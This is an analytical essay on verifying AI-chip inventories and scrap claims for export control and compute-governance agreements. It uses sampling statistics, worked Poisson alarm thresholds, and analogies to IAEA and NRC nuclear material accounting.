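Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a registry in which owners record where their chips are and update the entry when they sell one. Inspectors would visit the reported data centres and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If visits are too infrequent to catch chips being moved between visits, Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and perimeter controls. They estimate that the registry is feasible within a year, though millions of AI chips are already in use and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

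These proposals are much more specific about access than about statistics. Article V sets deadlines of 14, 90 and 120 days, but no sample size, tolerated number of discrepancies or false alarm probability. Scher and Thiergart's outline includes a random sample but doesn't give its size. Baker does point out that each check has to detect a smaller loss than the system as a whole must detect, because the losses that the checks tolerate add up. For example, if the limit is 300 hidden chips, three checks that could each miss 200 would be inadequate because together they could miss 600.

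### American chip-tracking law in December 2026

The United States is close to passing a law on tracking exported chips but had not passed one by December 4, 2026. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, Senate negotiators planned to add the Act to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century.

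Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed to join the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that the text could appear within days. Until it does, an earlier version is the best guide to the wording.

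*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered in June, would require every advanced AI chip exported for data-centre use to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year (Huizenga, 2026). The mechanism could be a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site, a regular declaration by a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, or software that estimates a chip's location by exchanging signals with a known server. A device is not required. The government could keep a record of each chip's location and user but would not have to. The amendment would not apply to chips inside the United States.

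Huizenga's text has no equivalent of the destruction rule. A company that makes the declaration must control the repair and disposal of its chips, but nothing requires an outsider to witness the disposal. Location signals can't settle whether a chip was scrapped, because a dead chip stops responding just like one that a smuggler has disconnected. If 3 percent of chips failed each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose contact with about eight a day through failure alone. The amendment would let officials require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. Without a way to verify scrap, officials would have to fall back on the loss-rate test to assess those reports.

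The standard of proof is also vague, because other mechanisms qualify if they show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, and the amendment does not define that phrase as a probability. The declaration that all chips are accounted for seems stricter, but a large site with a few wrong records could not honestly make it until its staff had resolved them all.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits in the March version are only "periodic". Operators who know when the auditors will arrive can move incriminating equipment out of the building first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the statistical point is right, because a sample gives the stated detection probability only if the operator cannot predict which chips the inspector will choose. Rehman also wants the record of chips to be compulsory, because a later treaty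 could use it. The record would help especially with chips that fail before a treaty begins.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that staff at NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

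NVIDIA has started to do some of this itself. On November 30 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking where GPUs are and whether they are genuine. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA also checks customers' sites after delivery. If NVIDIA recorded which GPUs stopped reporting and which of those were later returned as dead boards, it could produce the failure statistics that inspectors lack.

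### How many scrap claims to inspect

An inspectorate may not have the resources to witness every chip's destruction. It could instead let operators report failures, require them to keep the failed boards, and inspect a random sample of the claims. Suppose an operator reports $M$ chips as scrapped and $F$ of those claims are false. The inspector picks $n$ claims at random and asks to see the boards. For now, assume the inspector always recognises a false claim.

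The first claim is honest with probability $(M-F)/M$. If it is, $M-1$ claims remain, of which $M-F-1$ are honest, and so on. The sample contains no false claims with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{M-F-i}{M-i} = \binom{M-F}{n}\bigg/\binom{M}{n}$$

and the chance of finding at least one is $1 - P(\text{miss})$. For planning, it is accurate enough to use the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formula for sampling nuclear items, with false claims in place of missing items and $\beta$ as the acceptable chance of a miss:

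$$n \approx M\left(1-\beta^{1/F}\right)$$

With $M = 3{,}000$ and a detection probability of 95 percent ($\beta = 0.05$), the inspector needs about 30 inspections if 300 claims are false, but about 512 if only 16 are false.

| False claims among 3,000 | Inspections for 95% detection | Inspections if each false claim has an 80% chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 29 | 36 |
| 200 | 44 | 55 |
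| 50 | 174 | 218 |
| 16 | 512 | 640 |
| 5 | 1,352 | 1,690 |
| 1 | 2,850 | Impossible |

The loss-rate test has a 90 percent chance of detecting 200 false claims, but only if the inspector knows the failure rate exactly. Inspecting 44 of the boards reported dead has a better chance of detecting them and doesn't require knowing the failure rate. This advantage shrinks as the number of false claims falls, and to find a single false claim, the inspector must check nearly every board reported dead.

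A low failure rate makes false claims easier to detect because there are fewer honest claims mixed in with them. If the site scrapped 450 boards a year, as Delta's replacement rate suggests, 76 inspections would be enough to detect 16 false claims.

An agreement therefore has to specify how many stolen chips inspections must be able to detect. One way to choose the number is to start from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. They estimate that such a run would take 16 H100s about two years, so the draft lets clusters of up to 16 stay unmonitored. At the same speed, 300 stolen H100s would need about 39 days, and an inspector who visited once a year might arrive long after the run had finished. The run would take at least 90 days, the interval between register updates, if the thief had no more than about 130 chips. With quarterly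 visits and 750 scrap claims in each quarter, an inspector would need to check only 16 claims per visit to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false claim if 130 were false.

The decision also has to cover whole countries. If a government ran 100 sites like this one and took 16 chips from each, it would have 1,600 chips. An inspectorate would have to make about 51,200 inspections a year to catch the theft at every site separately. But if it sampled from a combined list of all 300,000 scrap claims, about 560 inspections would give it a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 1,600. It makes sense to set the target for the country first and to check individual sites more heavily only where there is reason for suspicion.

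### When an inspection can miss a false claim

Inspectors will sometimes look at a false claim and accept it. Let $q$ be the probability that they recognise one when they see it. A false claim is then both in the sample and recognised with probability $qn/M$, so the chance of missing them all is about

$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \left(1-\frac{qn}{M}\right)^F \quad\text{and}\quad n \approx \frac{M}{q}\left(1-\beta^{1/F}\right)$$

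The required sample grows by a factor of roughly $1/q$ (see the last column of the table). Even if inspectors check all 3,000 claims, they miss every false one with probability $(1-q)^F$, and no amount of sampling can reduce the risk below that. For 16 false claims, this probability is above 5 percent whenever $q$ is below about 0.17.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful when someone is trying to deceive the inspector. Huizenga's amendment counts attempts to falsify or spoof a security mechanism as tampering, and a diverter who falsifies one claim will probably use the same deception for the rest. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the inspectors cannot recognise any of the false claims, and otherwise they recognise all of them. The average recognition rate is still 80 percent, but the detection probability cannot exceed 80 percent even if they check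 every claim. Repeating the same kind of inspection would not help, but adding a second kind might, such as reading the number in the die on some of the sampled boards.

Honest mistakes can cause false alarms. If staff mistyped the serial numbers of scrapped boards at a rate of 0.29 percent, a sample of 512 honest claims would have a 77 percent chance of including at least one wrong number. Even a sample of 29 would have an 8 percent chance. Inspectors should therefore treat a mismatch as a discrepancy to resolve, with deadlines and standards of evidence like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, and raise an alarm only if the operator cannot produce the board.

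These checks work only if the operator closes the list of claims before the inspector draws the sample and keeps every listed board until the draw is over. An operator who could still edit the list would withdraw a false claim as soon as the inspector chose it, and if the boards were already shredded, there would be nothing to inspect. The operator can shred the boards that weren't chosen after the draw, so the storage room has to hold only the scrap from one inspection period.

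Sampling takes less work than certifying every destruction, but some false claims may go undetected. If 512 inspections turn up nothing, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 16 of the 3,000 claims are false. After 29 clean inspections, the inspector can be equally confident only that fewer than 300 are false. Any falsely reported chips that the sample missed would be off the book list for good, so they would not show up as missing in a later stocktaking. If every chip needed a destruction certificate, the stolen chips' serials would be found missing at the next inspection.

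## A complete test worked through for 100,000 chips

Once every scrapped chip has a destruction certificate, an inspector knows exactly which serial numbers should be on site and can test whether too many are missing. The fleet and error rates in this example are invented.

The operator's register lists 100,000 serials at the start of the year. During the year, 3,000 chips fail, and inspectors watch each one being destroyed and certify its serial. No new chips arrive, so the book list for the year-end inspection has 97,000 serials.

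### Before the scan

The inspectors first write down the rules. An item is one board with its own serial number. The false alarm probability for the whole inspection is at most 1 percent. Based on earlier audits, they expect an honest site to have two missing and two unlisted serials that remain unexplained after a search of fixed length.

They have to do this before they see any results. Otherwise, an inspector who found a result with a probability of 1.7 percent could clear the site by choosing a 1 percent limit or accuse it by choosing 5 percent. In the IAEA's glossary, analysts likewise choose the false alarm probability before they run a test.

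The operator must also commit to a book list before learning when the inspectors will come. At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA combines random short-notice inspections with "mailbox declarations", in which the operator regularly submits operating data to a secure electronic mailbox. If a chip operator submitted its register this way, it could not delete a missing chip's serial number after learning of an inspection.

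### From 60 missing serials to six

The inspectors scan every board without seeing the book list. When they compare the lists, 60 serials are missing and 45 are unlisted.

The inspectors first return to the rack position where the scanner recorded each unlisted serial and re-read the board. At 40 of the 45 positions, the board carries one of the missing serials, so the first reading was a misread. Correcting it removes one serial from the unlisted group and one from the missing group. Forty misreads in 97,000 readings is a rate of about 1 in 2,400. Inspectors would make roughly that many errors if they typed one serial in seven, at the 0.29 percent error rate for clinical data, and scanned the rest perfectly.

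That leaves 20 missing serials to look up in the records. Twelve are mistyped duplicates, which the operator created when it merged two databases just before the year began. Each has the same purchase record and rack position as a correct serial whose label the inspectors have read, and the manufacturer confirms that it never issued the mistyped number. The only others that the records explain are two boards that left in an approved transfer, which the operator recorded late. Inspectors at the receiving site have read both labels.

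| Stage | Missing serials | Unlisted serials | Net shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| After re-reading explains 40 pairs | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| After removing 12 duplicate entries | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| After posting 2 late transfers | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The corrected book list has 96,986 serials, and the inspectors have found 96,985 boards. An inspector who only counted the boards would see a shortage of one and probably end the inspection.

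The operator should correct the register without erasing anything. Under IAEA agreements, each correction must identify the earlier entry it changes, so a later inspector can check the correction. This matters because the verdict depends on the 14 explanations from the records. If even one is false, seven missing serials are unexplained instead of six, which is enough for an alarm.

### Testing the six missing serials

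With an expected count of two, the 1 percent test raises an alarm at seven or more unresolved missing serials. The site has six, and the probability of six or more is 1.7 percent, so it passes.

A pass is weak evidence that nothing is missing, since this test detects a theft of five chips only 59 percent of the time.

Whether five chips matter depends on the agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and they put the price of 16 at about $500,000 in 2025. Five would be worth about $156,000, which is enough to attract a thief but less than a third of the value of a 16-chip cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored.

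### Testing the five unlisted serials

An unlisted serial can show that someone has replaced a stolen chip with another, or has borrowed chips from a different site to fill the racks. The inspectors should look up all five serials in three places. If another site's register lists the board, it may be on loan. The IAEA sometimes inspects linked facilities simultaneously to stop them lending each other material between visits, and chip inspectors could do the same. If the serial is on a destruction certificate, either the inspector certified the wrong number or a supposedly shredded board still exists. A serial that has never been on any register may belong to an undeclared chip.

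Suppose these searches explain none of the five. If two are expected, the probability of five or more is 5.3 percent, so this test does not raise an alarm either.

Running two tests gives an honest operator two chances of a false alarm. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 1 percent limit by the number of tests, which allows each test a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm. The total chance then cannot exceed 1 percent, whether or not the two counts are independent. Here the threshold stays at seven for both tests because counts are whole numbers, and a threshold of seven already has a false alarm probability of only 0.45 percent. Together the tests raise a false alarm at most 0.91 percent of the time. If the expected count were five, the correction would raise each threshold from 12 to 13.

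Testing the total number of unresolved serials detects swaps better than testing each list separately. A thief who swaps five chips adds five serials to each list, or ten in all, and the two separate tests together detect this about 84 percent of the time. If the counts are independent Poisson, the inspectors expect four unresolved serials in total and raise an alarm at ten, so five swaps would always trigger it. But the test of the total would detect five chips taken without substitutes only 37 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the test of missing serials alone.

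The total in the example is 11. Independent errors would produce a total that high in only 0.28 percent of honest inspections, so this test would have raised an alarm at a site that passed the other two. The site may still be honest, because honest errors can also come in pairs. If every unresolved error came from an unrecorded exchange of one board for another, a total of 11 or more would require at least six exchanges, and the probability would again be 1.7 percent.

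The inspectors can't fairly add a test of the total once they have seen the results. But they have good reason to check whether the five unlisted boards are in positions that the register assigns to missing boards. If the parties to an agreement worry about swaps, they should decide in advance to test the total, and use past audits to estimate how often honest errors come in pairs.

### Changing the assumptions

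The result for the six missing serials depends heavily on the expected count of two. The table shows the results for other expected counts. Every threshold keeps the false alarm probability for missing serials at or below 1 percent.

| Unresolved missing serials at an honest site | Chance of six or more | Alarm at | Chance of detecting five stolen chips | Smallest theft detected with 90% probability |
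|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5 | 0.0014% | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Mean 2 | 1.7% | 7 | 59% | 7 |
| Mean 5 | 38% | 12 | 24% | 10 |
| Mean 2, clustered | 8.8% | 12 | 5.9% | 12 |

Six unexplained serials are an ordinary result at a site that normally has five, but very strong evidence of a change at a site that normally has one every two years.

The last row keeps the average at two but assumes a variance of six, three times the Poisson value. (The lost fuel rods at American reactors gave a factor of about 2.4, from only three events.) A negative binomial distribution with this mean and variance has a simple tail:

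$$P(X \ge n) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

Clustering the errors weakens the test more than raising the average number of errors to five. The threshold is 12 in both cases, but a clustered site often has no errors to add to the five discrepancies caused by theft.

A cluster of missing items should count as one event only after someone has found the misplaced form that explains it. If six missing boards were all on one pallet, a single misplaced form could explain them, so location should guide the search. But a thief who takes an eight-GPU server also leaves a cluster, and an inspector who scored it as one event would not raise an alarm.

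Removing the destruction certificates changes the results far more, because a thief could then report stolen chips as scrapped and the inspector would have to fall back on the loss-rate test. The uncertain failure rate gives a standard deviation of 503 chips, so a three-sigma alarm requires about 1,500 more losses than expected, or roughly 4,500 reported failures in total for the year. At the price given by Scher and colleagues, 1,500 H100s would cost about $47 million. The false alarm rate at this threshold is roughly 0.4 percent, compared with 0.135 percent for a normal distribution, because the uncertain failure rate skews the distribution.

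### Investigating every item

Nuclear inspectors would still investigate missing items after a passed test. The IAEA's glossary restricts the statistical evaluation of material unaccounted for (MUF) to areas that handle bulk material, and under the NRC's draft guide, plants investigate every incident of a missing item. If a routine check of items sets off an alarm, staff must assume a loss of at least five formula kilograms until further checks show otherwise. The guide's response plan need not start if the missing items total less than 50 grams, but this exemption is based on the size of the loss, not on probability.

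This is worth copying for chips, for two reasons. First, a missing kilogram of powder has no identity, but each of the six missing serials has a purchase record, a last known rack and probably a date when it was last detected on the network, so an investigator can trace each one separately. Second, if there were a threshold, a thief who knew that the alarm sounded at seven missing chips could take one or two a year and rarely set it off.

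The test result is also less reassuring than it seems. An honest site has exactly six unresolved missing serials in 1.2 percent of inspections. A site that has lost five chips to a thief has six in 27 percent, since only one ordinary error is needed to bring the total to six. The result is therefore about 22 times as likely after a theft of five. An inspector who put the probability of such a theft at 1 in 1,000 before the test should now put it at about 2 percent, and one who started at 1 in 100 should now put it at about 19 percent. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for theft, because it assumes the kind of theft that best fits the result, but the result is still a reason to keep looking.

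The case for a threshold is that many missing items will never be explained. When two unresolved serials are expected, 86 percent of inspections of honest operators will end with at least one. If each of those inspections counted as a violation, nearly every large operator would soon be found guilty. Without an agreed number, the inspectorate or a hostile government could also decide case by case which unresolved serials were suspicious. Operators are entitled to know in advance what result will lead to an accusation.

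These arguments are about different decisions, so an agreement can use both rules. Every unresolved serial should start an investigation, however few there are. The threshold should determine when the whole site comes under suspicion, with consequences such as a full recount, a freeze on transfers and a report to the other parties. The NRC has a similar second stage, in which a plant must notify it within 24 hours of an alarm passing its deadline unexplained.

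In the example, the six missing and five unlisted serials would stay open as individual cases. If one of the missing boards turns up, inspectors should check that it is genuine before closing the case, as the NRC's guide requires plants to remeasure an unsealed item that reappears. The operator should also fix the cause of the explained errors by changing how it merges databases, or the next merger will produce another dozen phantom chips.

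The six missing serials should also count towards a running total. If six more are still missing after the next inspection, the two-year total is 12. The expected total is four and the threshold for a 1 percent false alarm probability is ten, so the site would fail even though it had passed each year's test. If a thief takes four chips a year, the stolen chips alone would reach the four-year threshold of 16. The test would catch this thief just before they held more H100s than the draft by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitoring.

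The IAEA manual (1982) describes a simple chart for spotting such trends. The inspector adds up the differences between observed and expected values and plots the running sum. The points lie roughly along a straight line while the average stays the same, and a change of slope shows that the average has shifted. For the chips, two inspections with six missing serials each would put the running sum at plus eight. The manual treats the chart as a visual aid and uses a formal test to judge significance. This is also sensible for chips, since each extra test adds to the risk of a false alarm.

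### Estimating the expected number

The expected count of two comes from earlier audits, which might have provided very little data. Suppose five audits of similar sites left ten missing serials unresolved. The average is two, but the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 3.7. The inspector can allow for this uncertainty with the method for comparing a site with a reference fleet. The latest audit brings the total to 16 unresolved serials across six audits. If nothing has changed, each serial has a one in six chance of falling in the latest audit. The probability that six or more do so is 3.8 percent rather than 1.7 percent, and the alarm threshold rises from seven to eight.

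Past audits have another weakness, which is that some of the unresolved serials may have been thefts. An inspectorate can get cleaner evidence by planting errors itself. In a seeded count, one team secretly adds known discrepancies before the inspection and locks away the list. It might mistype some serials in the inspectors' copy of the register, or move some boards to the wrong room. The team that does the reconciliation treats these like any others. If $D$ is the usual number of missing serials after a first scan at an honest site, and $u$ is the share of planted errors that the team fails to explain, the expected number of unresolved serials is

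$$\lambda = D\,u$$

Suppose the inspectorate plants 300 errors and the team fails to explain ten of them. The estimate of $u$ is then 3.3 percent, and with 60 missing serials after a first scan, $\lambda$ is two. But the 95 percent confidence interval for $u$ runs from about 1.6 to 6 percent, so $\lambda$ could be from 1.0 to 3.6. The threshold would be five at the lower end and ten at the upper end, so six unresolved serials would raise an alarm at the lower end and pass comfortably at the upper end. The range is this wide even though the inspectorate planted five times as many errors as the site produces.

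Planted errors also have to be as hard to explain as real ones. If they are too easy, $u$ comes out too low and honest sites will face too many alarms. It would also be worth simulating some thefts by removing a few boards with the agreement of the operator's senior managers. If the reconciliation team explains any of those missing boards, it is accepting excuses too readily.

Repeating the count on a sample of boards reveals misreads but not wrong records. The sample has to be random, and the IAEA's manual warns inspectors not to trust their own sense of what is random. For items in rows, it suggests a computer-generated list of how many to skip before each check, which would suit racks of servers. Inspectors should not use the same list twice at one facility.

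Small samples give poor estimates here too. In the manual's example, inspectors check 48 of 360 items and find no defects. If they found two instead, scaling up would give an estimate of 15 defects in the whole group, but the 95 percent upper limit would be 44.

Pooling results from many sites is the best way to get a more reliable estimate. The IAEA does this to estimate measurement error, deriving "performance values" from years of paired readings by operators and inspectors, with separate values for each facility, type of material and method. A chip inspectorate could keep similar estimates for each way of reading serials and each kind of site.

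Whoever sets the threshold should be reluctant to drop outliers. If the five audits had left 7, 1, 1, 1 and 0 serials unresolved, dropping the seven as a fluke would lower the average from two to 0.75 and the threshold to four. If the true mean were two, honest sites would then fail 14 percent of the time. The IAEA's glossary warns that discarding outliers without a clear explanation can make results look less variable than they are. But the seven chips may have been stolen, in which case keeping that audit in the average would raise the threshold and make the next theft harder to detect. Later audits can sometimes show which it was, for instance by finding the boards behind a rack.

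### Why poor records should not raise the threshold

If each site's threshold depended only on its own history, an operator could raise it by keeping bad records. For example, if carelessness left ten missing serials unresolved at a typical inspection, the expected count would be ten, the alarm would sound at 19, and the smallest theft that the test detects with 90 percent probability would be 13 chips instead of seven. Someone might also make mistakes in the records deliberately to conceal a diversion, which is partly why the IAEA's manual has inspectors evaluate them.

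For measured material, the manual solves this with a ceiling on sigma-MUF. For a uranium fabrication plant, the ceiling is 0.3 percent of inventory or throughput, whichever is larger. The plant in the manual's example has an output of 240,000 kg, which puts its ceiling at 720 kg. Its actual sigma-MUF is 212 kg, so the test uses 212 kg. If it were 1,000 kg, the test would still use 720 kg, and the agency would tell the government that the plant's measurements were below standard.

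A chip agreement could set a similar ceiling of, say, two unresolved missing serials per 100,000 chips. The test would use the site's own expected number or the ceiling, whichever is lower. A careful operator that averages 0.5 unresolved missing serials would have a threshold of four. This threshold is lower than the one for an operator at the ceiling, but the careful operator's false alarm probability would also be lower, at 0.18 percent compared with 0.45 percent.

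The objection is that careless but honest operators would fail constantly. With an average of ten and a threshold of seven, such a site would trigger the alarm at 87 percent of inspections, far above the 1 percent limit. This is a real drawback, and those alarms should not be called evidence of theft. An agreement could have a separate finding for them, that the accounts are too poor to show whether chips are missing. The manual similarly warns that when a nuclear plant's mistakes far outweigh its measurement error, evaluating MUF may not be meaningful until the plant has brought those mistakes under control. A chip operator in this position would have to accept more frequent inspections until it improved its records, which it can control in a way that it cannot control the failure rate of its chips.
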